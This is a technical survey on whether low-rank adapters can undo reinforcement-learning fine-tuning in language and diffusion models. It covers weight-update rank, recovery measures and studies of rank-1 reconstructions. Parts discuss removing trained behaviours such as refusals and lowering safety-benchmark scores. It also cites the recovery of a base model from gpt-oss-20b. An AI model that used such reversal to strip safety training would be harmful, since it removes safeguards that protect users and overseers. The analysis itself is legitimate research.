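# Whether low-rank adapters can reverse reinforcement-learning fine-tuning in language and diffusion models

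## Training stages, low-rank adapters and three meanings of reversal

Developers train language models and text-to-image models in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. It produces a *base model*, which can continue a text or turn random noise into a picture but has not been trained in how to respond to users. Later stages adjust the same weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, until the model follows instructions, reasons before it answers, declines some requests or produces pictures people prefer.

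A low-rank adapter (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) is a small trained correction to a network's weights, often less than one per cent of their size. People normally use one to add a skill, but it might also be able to undo a later training stage. Whether it can depends on how that stage changed the weights and on what counts as recovering the earlier model.

### The stages of a language model

Pretraining raises the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code.

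Midtraining keeps that objective but changes the training text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Typically, developers mix specialised text, such as code, mathematics or worked instructions, into general text, and the phase is shorter than pretraining but longer than the fine-tuning that follows. If the mix contains no general text, the procedure is called continued pretraining. The Olmo developers used 100 billion tokens for midtraining and deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. They then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, with many long documents, so that the model could handle longer inputs, and they call the result Olmo 3 Base. Strictly, a base model is the model at the end of pretraining. Olmo 3 Base has gone through two more stages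 and has already been trained on instruction data, so anyone who wants to restore "the base model" has to say which model they mean.

Post-training covers everything after that. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) optimises the probability of example responses to given prompts, which is still next-token prediction on a much smaller and more selective text. Reinforcement learning works differently: the model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the score comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, worked with a small version of the whole sequence on the 7-billion-weight model LLaMA: 10,000 examples for SFT, 10,000 instructions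 with preference judgements for the reward model and 20,000 instructions for the reinforcement learning itself. That last step maximises

expected reward − β × KL(current model ‖ reference model)

where the second term penalises drift away from a reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. (KL divergence, the measure of drift, gets its definition below.) The reference is usually the SFT model, so the penalty holds the model close to a version that already answers like an assistant, and only indirectly to the base model.

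Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of responses, without a reward model, raising the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) optimises a score that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's outputs. In language models it overlaps with SFT, because the example responses used in SFT often come from another model. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the whole instruction set that Sun and colleagues used.

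Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning model of the family, went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. For the 32-billion-weight version, the stages up to Olmo 3 Base took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. Repeat runs at different settings took up a good part of those 9 days. The developers released the model from the end of every stage, so researchers can compare the weights before and after a single stage. They also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a 7-billion-weight variant in which RLVR starts directly from Olmo 3 Base. Other open releases lack the earlier weights needed for such comparisons. For example, Qwen 3 32B has no released base model.

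### The stages of an image model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pretraining objective. A known amount of noise is added to a training image, and the network is trained to estimate that noise by minimising the squared error. Some newer models predict a velocity, the direction from noise towards image, instead of the noise.

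*SeFi-Image* (2026) describes one of these, and its training stages match those for text quite well. Pretraining used 450 million captioned images at rising resolution. Continual training, the nearest thing to midtraining, used 9 million carefully selected images. SFT used only 650,000, with an emphasis on hard prompts, visual appeal and legible text.

Distillation serves a different purpose in diffusion models than in language models. It trains a fast student to match a slow teacher, and the SeFi-Image student generates an image in 4 steps, compared with 50 for the SFT model. Reinforcement learning then optimises a reward for following the prompt, visual quality, freedom from artefacts and correct text. In each round, the model generates 12 candidates for each of 400 groups of prompts, and training pushes it towards the best candidates and away from the worst. *Z-Image* (2025) uses the same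 order of stages. Its reinforcement-learning stage uses DPO first, then GRPO, which scores each output against others from the same prompt.

The objective that Uehara and colleagues give for reinforcement learning has the same shape as in RLHF: average reward, minus α times the KL divergence from the pretrained model. They also give the distribution of images that maximises it,

p_tuned(x) ∝ p_pre(x) × exp(r(x)/α)

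where r(x) is the reward of image x. An image becomes more or less likely according to its reward, and as long as rewards are finite, nothing the earlier model could draw drops to zero. On paper, then, the step is reversible: multiply by exp(−r(x)/α), rescale, and p_pre comes back. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the exponential can make a low-reward image so rare that nobody would ever see one. The formula also concerns probabilities only. How large a change of weights the return journey would take is a separate matter, and that is where rank comes in.

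### Weight updates and LoRA

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices. For each matrix, the *weight update* of a training stage is the difference

ΔW = W_after − W_before

and undoing the stage exactly means adding −ΔW to every matrix. The updates of successive stages add up. Someone who holds only the finished model has the total and cannot read off the separate terms.

LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheap way of fine-tuning, leaves the original matrix W alone and trains a correction of restricted form:

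W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B is m by r and A is r by n, where r, the adapter's rank, is small. The constant α (unrelated to the penalty strength above) scales the correction. A maps the input to r numbers, and B maps those to m numbers. The correction can therefore respond to at most r independent directions in its input, whatever the training data. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model.

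A rank-r adapter for an m by n matrix has r × (m + n) trainable numbers, the count used in *LoRA Without Regret* by the AI company Thinking Machines. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. Its rank-16 adapter has 16 × 8192 = 131,072, or 0.78 per cent as many. The adapter would be as large as the matrix only at rank 2048. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank-4 adapters on two of the four kinds of attention matrix.

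"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" bases its method on the hypothesis that the weight change in fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank". Its results support a weaker claim, that some low-rank change was enough for the tasks it tested. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, and it may well reach the same skill through a change of much higher rank. This is a problem for reversal, because an adapter has to cancel the update that training actually made.

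### Singular values and effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes these directions visible by writing any matrix M as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ and outputs the result along the direction u. The v directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the u directions. The pieces are ordered from largest σ to smallest, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero.

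By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no matrix of rank r or less is closer to M than the sum of its r largest pieces. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, and the distance that remains is √(σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …). When M is ΔW, this is the smallest part of the weight update that any rank-r adapter can leave uncancelled.

Plain rank is a poor summary of a trained update. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) points out that a matrix of large rank may have a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones. Rounding error alone can give ΔW a small component in nearly every direction. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli proposed a version of rank that need not be a whole number. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives values pᵢ that can be treated as probabilities. The effective rank is e^H,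 where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is their entropy. It equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are the same, and falls as a few of them come to dominate.

A matrix with singular values 10, 5, 1 and 1 has rank 4 and an effective rank of about 2.7. The two largest singular values account for 125/127, or 98 per cent, of the summed squares, so a rank-2 approximation would lose very little. Effective ranks from different papers may not be comparable, because the definition can vary. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) notes that the probabilities used to compute effective rank can equally well be calculated from the squares of the singular values instead of the values themselves, which lowers this matrix's effective rank to 1.8.

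### What it can mean to get a model back

*Weight recovery*, the strictest standard, requires the numbers in the matrices to return to their original values. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) separates this goal from the recovery of a model's abilities, and measures it by the mean squared error between recovered and original weights in each matrix. The paper averages the logarithms of these errors so that a few bad matrices do not dominate the result. If nine matrices have an error of 10⁻¹² and a tenth has 10⁻⁴, the plain average is 10⁻⁵, while the logarithmic average corresponds to about 10⁻¹¹. The second figure describes the typical matrix better, but it hides the one that might spoil the output. Either figure needs to be compared with the error before reversal, since a lightly fine-tuned model is already close to its original.

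*Distribution recovery* asks for less. The model should give the same probabilities as the earlier one, by whatever weights. The standard measure is the KL divergence. For two models that assign probabilities p(y) and q(y) to each possible next token y,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two agree completely. It also depends on the order. If the base model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the recovered model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51 from base to recovered and 0.37 the other way round. A full calculation over every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so, as Sun and colleagues describe, many implementations sample tokens from p and use ln p(y) − ln q(y) for each. The average is right and the individual values are very noisy.

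A KL figure applies only to the kind of text on which it was measured. A model could closely match its base on web pages and still behave like an assistant when the input looks like a chat. The measurement also requires the true base model, which is missing in the cases where people most want it. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech, trained a small adapter in August 2025 to turn gpt-oss-20b back into a base model. He claimed to have recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", but expressly not its weights.

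The probability of a finished image is hard to compute for a diffusion model, but in the standard formulation each denoising step samples from a normal distribution around a predicted mean. If two models use the same variance at a step, the KL divergence between them at that step is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. Summing this over the denoising steps and averaging over images sampled from the first model gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the models' distributions of finished images. Both models must take the same steps, so this method can't compare a 4-step student with a 50-step teacher.

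*Behaviour removal* is the loosest standard. It requires removing one trained behaviour, but not restoring the rest of the earlier model. It is measured as a rate, such as the share of test prompts that the model refuses or the share of images with a look that the reward favoured. The target is the earlier model's rate, which may not be zero. If a model refuses less often than its base did, that is a new change rather than a return to the earlier behaviour.

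Meeting a stricter standard implies meeting the looser ones, but not the reverse. Identical weights give identical probabilities, and identical probabilities give the same rate of every behaviour. However, swapping a network's hidden units reorders its weights without changing the function it computes, so a model can recover the original distribution perfectly and still have a large weight error. A model can also recover one behaviour without recovering the distribution, since it may stop refusing but still write like an assistant in every other respect.

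### Two cases that algebra settles

If the fine-tune was a LoRA and the adapter is available, reversal is easy. Hu and colleagues mention that subtracting BA, with its scale factor, from the merged weights recovers W, which makes it convenient to switch between tasks. The correction −(α/r)BA has rank at most r, so a rank-r adapter can undo a rank-r fine-tune exactly, apart from rounding. If the adapter was never merged into the weights, removing it is enough. For alignment training, however, Horwitz and colleagues knew in 2024 of no foundation model released in several versions that had used LoRA.

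The opposite case is a fine-tune that changed every weight and left an update of full rank. No low-rank change can fully restore the original weights, because the singular values it leaves out remain as error. The size of that error depends on how quickly the singular values fall. If all 4096 singular values of an update were equal, the best rank-16 adapter would cancel 0.4 per cent of their summed squares. If they fell steeply, it might cancel nearly everything. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning produced updates with an effective rank consistently above 400, in matrices whose rank cannot exceed 768. A rank-8 LoRA update has rank at most 8, and by their accuracy figures it learned the task about as well.

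That rules out weight recovery for such a model but leaves the other two standards open. The theorem treats errors in every direction of a matrix equally, but the inputs that reach the matrix in practice may have almost no component in most of those directions. A large remaining error in the weights could therefore make almost no difference to the output. An adapter trained on outputs also need not match the largest singular components of −ΔW, because it can offset in one layer a change that fine-tuning made in another. However, the remaining error could just as well preserve the behaviour that someone wanted to remove, and the singular values alone are not enough to tell which will happen.

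## How much of a reinforcement-learning update is low-rank

Full-weight reinforcement learning does not require its update to be low-rank. Since 2025, some researchers have reported that one direction per matrix accounts for nearly all the benefit of training, while others have reported that the updates are nearly full rank. Both findings can be true of the same matrix, and neither establishes whether a small adapter could undo the training.

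### One direction per matrix

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) computed ΔW, the change made by full-weight reinforcement learning, for each weight matrix. They kept only the largest component of its SVD, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, scaled it up until its norm (the square root of its summed squared entries) matched that of ΔW, and added it to the base model. Each matrix in the resulting model differs from its base version by a rank-1 matrix, as it would after training a rank-1 LoRA.

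On average, these reconstructed models kept 99.17 per cent of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families, and most had between 7 and 32 billion weights. The abstract lists 8 models and 7 algorithms, while the introduction lists 13 and 10. Both algorithm counts seem to include the SFT and distillation runs used as controls. The main reinforcement-learning algorithms were PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, which differ mainly in how they turn rewards into weight changes. Nearly all the training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. One exception was a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that learned Kuhn poker, a very simple card game, by playing against itself. The fully trained model won 65 per cent of the time against a Gemini model, and its rank-1 version won 62 per cent.

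Cai and colleagues measure recovery by dividing the reconstructed model's accuracy by the trained model's. This is generous, because a base model that is already good at mathematics scores well with no update at all. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured Qwen3-8B-Base at 73.9 per cent on the MATH benchmark before RLVR and 88.5 per cent after. The base model alone would therefore count as 84 per cent recovery, though a score of 99 per cent would still mean recovering 94 per cent of the gain.

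The rescaling matters more for reversal. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength of the added top piece, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off and peaked when the piece's norm was about 0.7 of the full update's norm. In their DAPO run, the top piece made up only 19.3 per cent of the update before rescaling. If that percentage refers to the squared norm, the piece at the best setting was 1.6 times as strong as reinforcement learning had made it. If it refers to the norm itself, the piece was 3.6 times as strong. The experiment therefore shows that an amplified top piece is enough to produce the gain, but not that the piece produced it at its trained strength.

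A low-rank update may be enough partly because the trained model rarely chooses a different token from the base model. Cai and colleagues fed the trained model's worked answers to the base model token by token and recorded where the base model assigned a higher probability to another token. These disagreements were relatively rare, and many fell on opening words such as "Alright" or turning points such as "But" and "Wait". When the base model was given just the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's answer and generated the rest itself, it came close to the fully trained model's accuracy. A benchmark score can therefore change a lot when the model's probabilities change only slightly, so recovering the score is weak evidence that the distribution has been recovered.

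The controls gave very different results. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, relative to each row's fully trained model. In on-policy distillation, the student learns from a teacher on text the student wrote.

| Training | Average norm of update | Share in top piece | Top piece only | Top 10% of pieces | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
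| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% | 74.5% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 46.8% |
| Distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 23.3% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that SFT and distillation lack the rank-1 property. The scores support this, but the concentration of the update can't fully explain them, because distillation has a larger share of its update in the top piece than DPO and still scores far worse. In every case, the larger the update, the less the top piece recovers. The SFT reconstruction scores 2.5 per cent, far below the untouched Qwen3-8B-Base from which the SFT run started. The reconstruction must therefore have badly damaged the model, plausibly by forcing the whole norm of a large update into one direction.

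The right-hand column is harder to explain, because at 90 per cent of the pieces almost no rescaling is needed. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) removed the weakest 17 per cent of directions, which held about 1 per cent of the squared norm, from the post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B and found no measurable change on grade-school mathematics. But Cai and colleagues removed fewer directions from their SFT update and lost more than half the score, so the control rows are probably less reliable than the DAPO row.

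Wei and colleagues also report that "rank 1" is enough in three Qwen models trained on MATH for 500 steps, but their rank describes a matrix's path over training rather than its final update. For each matrix, they flatten the update at every training step into a row, stack the rows and take the SVD of the stack. One direction accounts for most of the movement, and the distance travelled along it grows almost linearly with training. Reshaped into a matrix, that direction can have any rank up to the maximum. With a single checkpoint, the stack would have only one row, so every update would be "rank 1" in this sense. The result therefore gives no reason to expect that a rank-1 adapter could hold the update.

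### The same update at nearly full rank

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined the individual entries of ΔW instead of its singular components. Across ten published models and seven algorithms, including DPO and other preference methods, between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed the same, though storage in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, exaggerates this sparsity. The changed weights lay in almost every layer and matrix. Yet in the four models whose ranks they report, the update matrices averaged 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum possible rank.

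A matrix can be both sparse and full-rank. The 4096 by 4096 identity matrix, for example, has rank 4096, though only 0.02 per cent of its entries are nonzero. We therefore can't tell how large an adapter must be by counting the changed weights.

The apparent conflict with the rank-1 result goes away in a small example. Take a 401 by 401 update with one singular value of 10 and 400 singular values of 1. Its squared norm is 100 + 400 = 500, so the top piece holds 20 per cent of it. To match the norm of the whole update, √500 = 22.4, the top piece needs multiplying by 2.24. The rank of this matrix depends heavily on the measure:

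| Measure | Value (maximum 401) |
|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 401 |
| Effective rank, from the entropy of the singular values | 388 |
| Directions needed to hold 90% of the squared norm | 351 |
| Participation ratio, 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is each direction's share of the squared norm | 24 |
| Stable rank, the squared norm divided by the largest squared singular value | 5 |

An update can be "nearly full rank" even if "rank 1 suffices" on a benchmark, because rank counts the matrix's directions regardless of the inputs, while the benchmark tests the update only on certain inputs. Suppose mathematics prompts produce inputs that lie mostly along the top direction, and the other 400 directions respond to inputs that are rare in the benchmark. The top direction alone, scaled up, would then reproduce the benchmark score.

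Altaf measured real updates in this way and compared them with random matrices of the same shape. In an SFT update of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97 per cent of the singular values exceeded 1 per cent of the largest, against 99.6 per cent for a random matrix. The update looks almost random by that count, but its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than the random matrix's. The updates in all thirteen pairs of released models that Altaf examined had a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones.

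Some of the weaker directions in an update may come from rounding rather than training. In the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, 52 per cent of the entries of ΔW were exactly zero. Altaf simulated the error from rounding weights to bfloat16 and found that only 3 per cent of the update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce. Yet the update's rank, measured by counting directions, was 92 per cent of full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues do not state the tolerance they used to compute rank, so rounding may account for part of their figures too.

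A strong top direction in an update is not evidence that the model has learned preferences or reasoning. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the preference labels swapped in a random half, which left no overall preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65 per cent of the time, and the control did so 51 per cent of the time, but their updates had almost the same stable rank. The most concentrated update came from training on Wikipedia text with its words scrambled.

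### What the tail does

If the tail were only rounding and training noise, removing it should not hurt performance. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, tested this outside mathematics. They describe the same spectrum in RLVR updates, with one large singular value, a fast initial drop and then a slow, nearly linear decline. The tail holds almost all of the squared norm. They built rank-1 models as Cai and colleagues did, including the rescaling, and compared each with the full model on IF-Eval (following checkable instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) and SafetyBench (questions about safety).

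| Model | IF-Eval, full → rank 1 | MMLU, full → rank 1 | SafetyBench, full → rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

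The four Qwen-based models lost about 4 points on SafetyBench and about 3 on MMLU, and three of them lost between 3 and 8 points on IF-Eval. Ye and colleagues infer that the top direction switches on reasoning while the tail maintains safety, knowledge and instruction following.

Their own table suggests a different reading, because it shows that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the starting point of Qwen2.5-7B-R1, scores 78.3 on SafetyBench with no reinforcement-learning update. The full update barely changes that score, and the rank-1 update lowers it by 5 points. The starting model has neither the top piece nor the tail, so its safety behaviour can't be stored in the tail. More likely, the amplified top piece does some damage. Either the tail offsets this damage in the full model, or the amplification itself causes it. Running the top piece at its original strength on the same tests would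 help distinguish these explanations. Ye and colleagues report no such run and say that the unscaled piece would be too small to have an effect.

They attribute the Llama exception to the model's training history. It went through SFT, then GRPO, then more SFT on distilled reasoning, and ΔW combines all three. SFT makes large changes, so the top piece of ΔW no longer isolates the reinforcement learning. Dropping the tail raised SafetyBench by 21 points, perhaps because it removed much of the damage from SFT and moved the model part of the way back to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This looks more like a partial reversal than anything in the Qwen rows, but it doesn't show whether the model kept its reasoning ability.

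Ye and colleagues also discarded the tail during training, on a task in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. Every ten steps, they reduced the accumulated update to its top piece and resumed training from there. Reward on the training problems was much lower than with ordinary GRPO, but accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower. Much of the tail's benefit on this task was therefore a better fit to the training problems. SafetyBench scores fell in this experiment too.

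Ye and colleagues also cite the tail's smooth, regular decline as evidence that it is not noise. This evidence is weak because the singular values of a large random matrix decline smoothly too. The changes in benchmark scores are better evidence that the tail has some effect, though they don't identify what it does.

### A compact core in the base model's coordinates

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, looked for structure in how the update relates to the matrix it modifies. They write the base matrix as W₀ = UΣVᵀ and keep only its k strongest directions. Next they reduce ΔW to its own k largest pieces, ΔW_k, and express what remains in the base model's directions:

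M = UᵀΔW_kV,  W_new = W₀ + UMVᵀ

The k by k matrix M describes how training reconnected the directions the base model already used. Its diagonal entries strengthen or weaken an existing connection from one input direction to its output direction. Off-diagonal entries link an input direction to a different output direction, which the paper calls rewiring. If k were the full rank of a square matrix, the projection would change nothing, so the method is informative only when a small k is enough.

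For three strong reasoning models it was. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Starting model | Full update | Projected update | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 31.7% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 1% |
| Polaris, 4B | 72.5% | 78.8% | 78.0% | 10% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think, 32B | 74.5% | 79.6% | 78.9% | 1% |
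| OLMo 3.1 RL-Zero Math, 7B | 22.1% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 30% |

In the first three rows, reinforcement learning started from a model already post-trained to reason. In the last row, it started from Olmo 3 Base, improved the model far more, and needed 30 per cent of the rank. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, 30 per cent is rank 1,229. An ordinary LoRA of that rank would have 60 per cent as many parameters as the matrix, compared with 2 per cent for a LoRA at 1 per cent of the rank.

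This seems to conflict with the result of Cai and colleagues, who also started from base models but needed only one direction. Rescaling may explain part of the difference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues leave each piece at its trained strength, so they may need more pieces to produce the same effect. Qwen's base models may also already have been closer to reasoning well.

The controls support a weaker claim than the paper makes. On OLMo 3.1 Think, adding the top 1 per cent of ΔW without projection gave 75.5 per cent on AIME 2025, against 75.2 with projection and 75.8 for the full update. Projection helped more when the model had many attempts. With 32 tries per problem, the projected version solved 28 of the 30 problems and the unprojected version solved 26. On DeepScaleR, keeping only the diagonal of M gave 30.7 per cent on AIME 2024, slightly below the starting model, while keeping only the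 off-diagonal entries gave 38.5, so mixing directions evidently matters more than rescaling them. However, replacing the base model's directions with random ones still gave 36.7 per cent, which is more than half of the gain.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report limits to the method. JustRL, a model trained with more than 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, scored about 52 per cent on AIME 2024, but its projected version scored only 43 per cent. The projection also worked poorly for reinforcement learning on code that started directly from a base model. It worked when SFT had first taught the model the required formats and the projection used the SFT model's directions. The researchers suggest that the compact part of the update covers abilities the starting model already has, and that longer or more forceful training adds new material that the projection misses.

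### Adding a piece and deleting it

All these reconstructions add part of the update to the earlier model, which tests whether that part is *sufficient* for the gain. Reversal subtracts part of the update from the trained model, so it depends on whether that part is *necessary*, that is, whether W_RL − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ behaves like the base model.

Even if one piece of the update produces the whole gain at its trained strength, deleting it may not remove the gain, because accuracy levels off. If effects simply added up, the rest of the update would contribute nothing, and deleting the piece would remove the gain. Suppose instead that a model solves the problems once some internal quantity reaches 1, and that the top piece adds 1.2 and the tail 1.0. Either is enough alone, so a rank-1 adapter that exactly cancelled the top piece would leave the model reasoning as well as before.

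The update shows signs of this kind of redundancy. Cai and colleagues added other pieces of it to the base model, one at a time. The top piece worked best, but several others with large singular values also raised accuracy substantially. They interpret these pieces as contributing to the same pattern of improvement. If so, removing the top piece may leave much of the improvement in place. The random projection that recovered more than half of DeepScaleR's gain also suggests redundancy.

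Researchers have run one deletion experiment on RLVR models, but it removed a different component of the update, the changes to the singular values. *ISO* (2026) kept the trained matrices' singular vectors and restored the base model's singular values. Most of the gains survived, so the changes to the singular values were not necessary for them. Combining the trained singular values with the base model's singular vectors did not give comparable gains, so those changes were not sufficient either. An adapter would therefore mainly have to undo the changes to the singular vectors. This is consistent with the diagonal-only result for DeepScaleR, but it does not show how many directions of ΔW the adapter would have to remove.

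Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing test in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*. They trained rank-64 LoRAs with DPO on tasks whose answers a program can check, then split each trained adapter into its 16 largest directions and the other 48. Loading only the 48, which is the same as deleting the top 16 from the tuned model, gave a model that stayed close to the base model on familiar tasks, unfamiliar tasks and trick questions. For these adapters, the top 16 directions were necessary for the visible change in behaviour.

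That is encouraging for reversal, but with large reservations. The training was DPO, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to full-weight training. A rank-64 adapter lacks the thousands of weaker directions that a full-weight update can have, which could sustain a behaviour. Even in these adapters, the effects of the directions were not simply additive. In one of the two runs, the top 16 alone did better on unfamiliar tasks than either the base model or the complete adapter. Training restricted to the top 16 directions did not reach the full result, so the weaker directions had some use during learning that is not apparent from the finished adapter.

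As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the deletion test for a full-weight reinforcement-learning update. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, comes close. Its reinforcement-learning updates had an average participation ratio of 2.5 out of a possible 32. The researchers saved the singular vectors and proposed two follow-up experiments. One would patch the top direction into the earlier model to see whether this reproduces the gain in legal moves. The other would remove that direction from the trained model to see whether the gain disappears.

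A deletion that reversed the behaviour could still fail to recover the base weights. In the 401-direction example, the trained matrix lies 22.4 from the base matrix, and deleting the top piece brings it to 20, only 11 per cent closer. If the other 400 directions sustained the behaviour, an adapter might have to subtract an amplified version of the top piece, just as Cai and colleagues added one. The top direction would then go from +10 to −12.4, leaving the matrix 23.5 from the base, further away than before the reversal.

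## Why reinforcement learning can be learned by a very small adapter

In reinforcement learning, a model may write several thousand tokens of reasoning and receive only a single number indicating whether its answer is right or wrong. Thinking Machines argued in 2025 that a very small adapter should be able to store everything a model can learn from such feedback, and experiments in mathematics have mostly supported this. The argument applies only partly to undoing the training, which is a different task.

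### Bits per episode

The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In each episode the model writes one answer, and the training program computes S, the direction in weight space that would make this answer more likely. It then multiplies S by the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than average. The product is the update G. Since S depends only on the current model and the answer it happened to write, anything G reveals about the reward function R must come through the advantage:

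I(G; R | training so far) ≤ H(advantage)

Here, I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another, and H is entropy. If answers are graded only as right or wrong, an episode supplies at most one bit, and usually less. A problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time yields 0.47 bits per attempt, and one it always or never solves yields none.

Supervised training provides far more information than reinforcement learning because every token of the example is a target. Thinking Machines estimates the typical loss at about 1 bit per token, so a 1,000-token example can carry up to 1,000 bits.

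How much an adapter can hold is a matter for measurement. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random token sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and counted how many bits of each sequence the adapter had stored. Rank-1 adapters on two small Qwen2.5 models held 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained parameter. These are lower bounds, since the figures were still rising when training stopped, and nobody has repeated the measurement on an 8-billion-weight model. At 2 bits per parameter, the comparison looks like this:

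| Item | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on MATH | 10,000 problems × 32 answers × 1 bit | 320,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model | 10,400 steps × 512 answers × 1 bit | 5.3 million |
| SFT on as many answers as the MATH run | 320,000 answers × 1,000 tokens × 1 bit | 320 million |
| Capacity of a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B | 3 million parameters × 2 bits | 6 million |

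The MATH run would use about 5 per cent of the adapter's capacity. Memorising the same number of supervised answers would need more than 50 times that full capacity, although learning what the answers have in common would need much less.

The one-bit limit applies to information about the reward, so an update can still store other information. Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition with SFT and with GRPO, to about the same accuracy. The adapter stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples with SFT and about 57 with GRPO. The model already got most of the sums right, so GRPO kept reinforcing complete correct answers. When the researchers planted random two-digit codes that the model could only guess, the adapter stored 92 per cent of their bits with SFT and none with GRPO.

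S also contains random details of the answers the model sampled. In full-weight training, these details can spread over thousands of directions even though they carry no information about the task. That would help explain how a run that supplies so few useful bits can produce a nearly full-rank update.

Bit counts are a poor guide to how fast or how well training works. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that SFT on the answers from a reinforcement-learning run is not orders of magnitude more efficient than the policy gradient, as it should be if bit counts determined efficiency. Spare capacity doesn't guarantee success either. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to handle insurance claims from 2,700 example conversations, and a rank-128 LoRA scored 2.10 for task success, against 4.47 for full fine-tuning. Even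 a rank-32 adapter on that model has about 87 million parameters, so the conversations would have had to average about 65,000 tokens to fill it.

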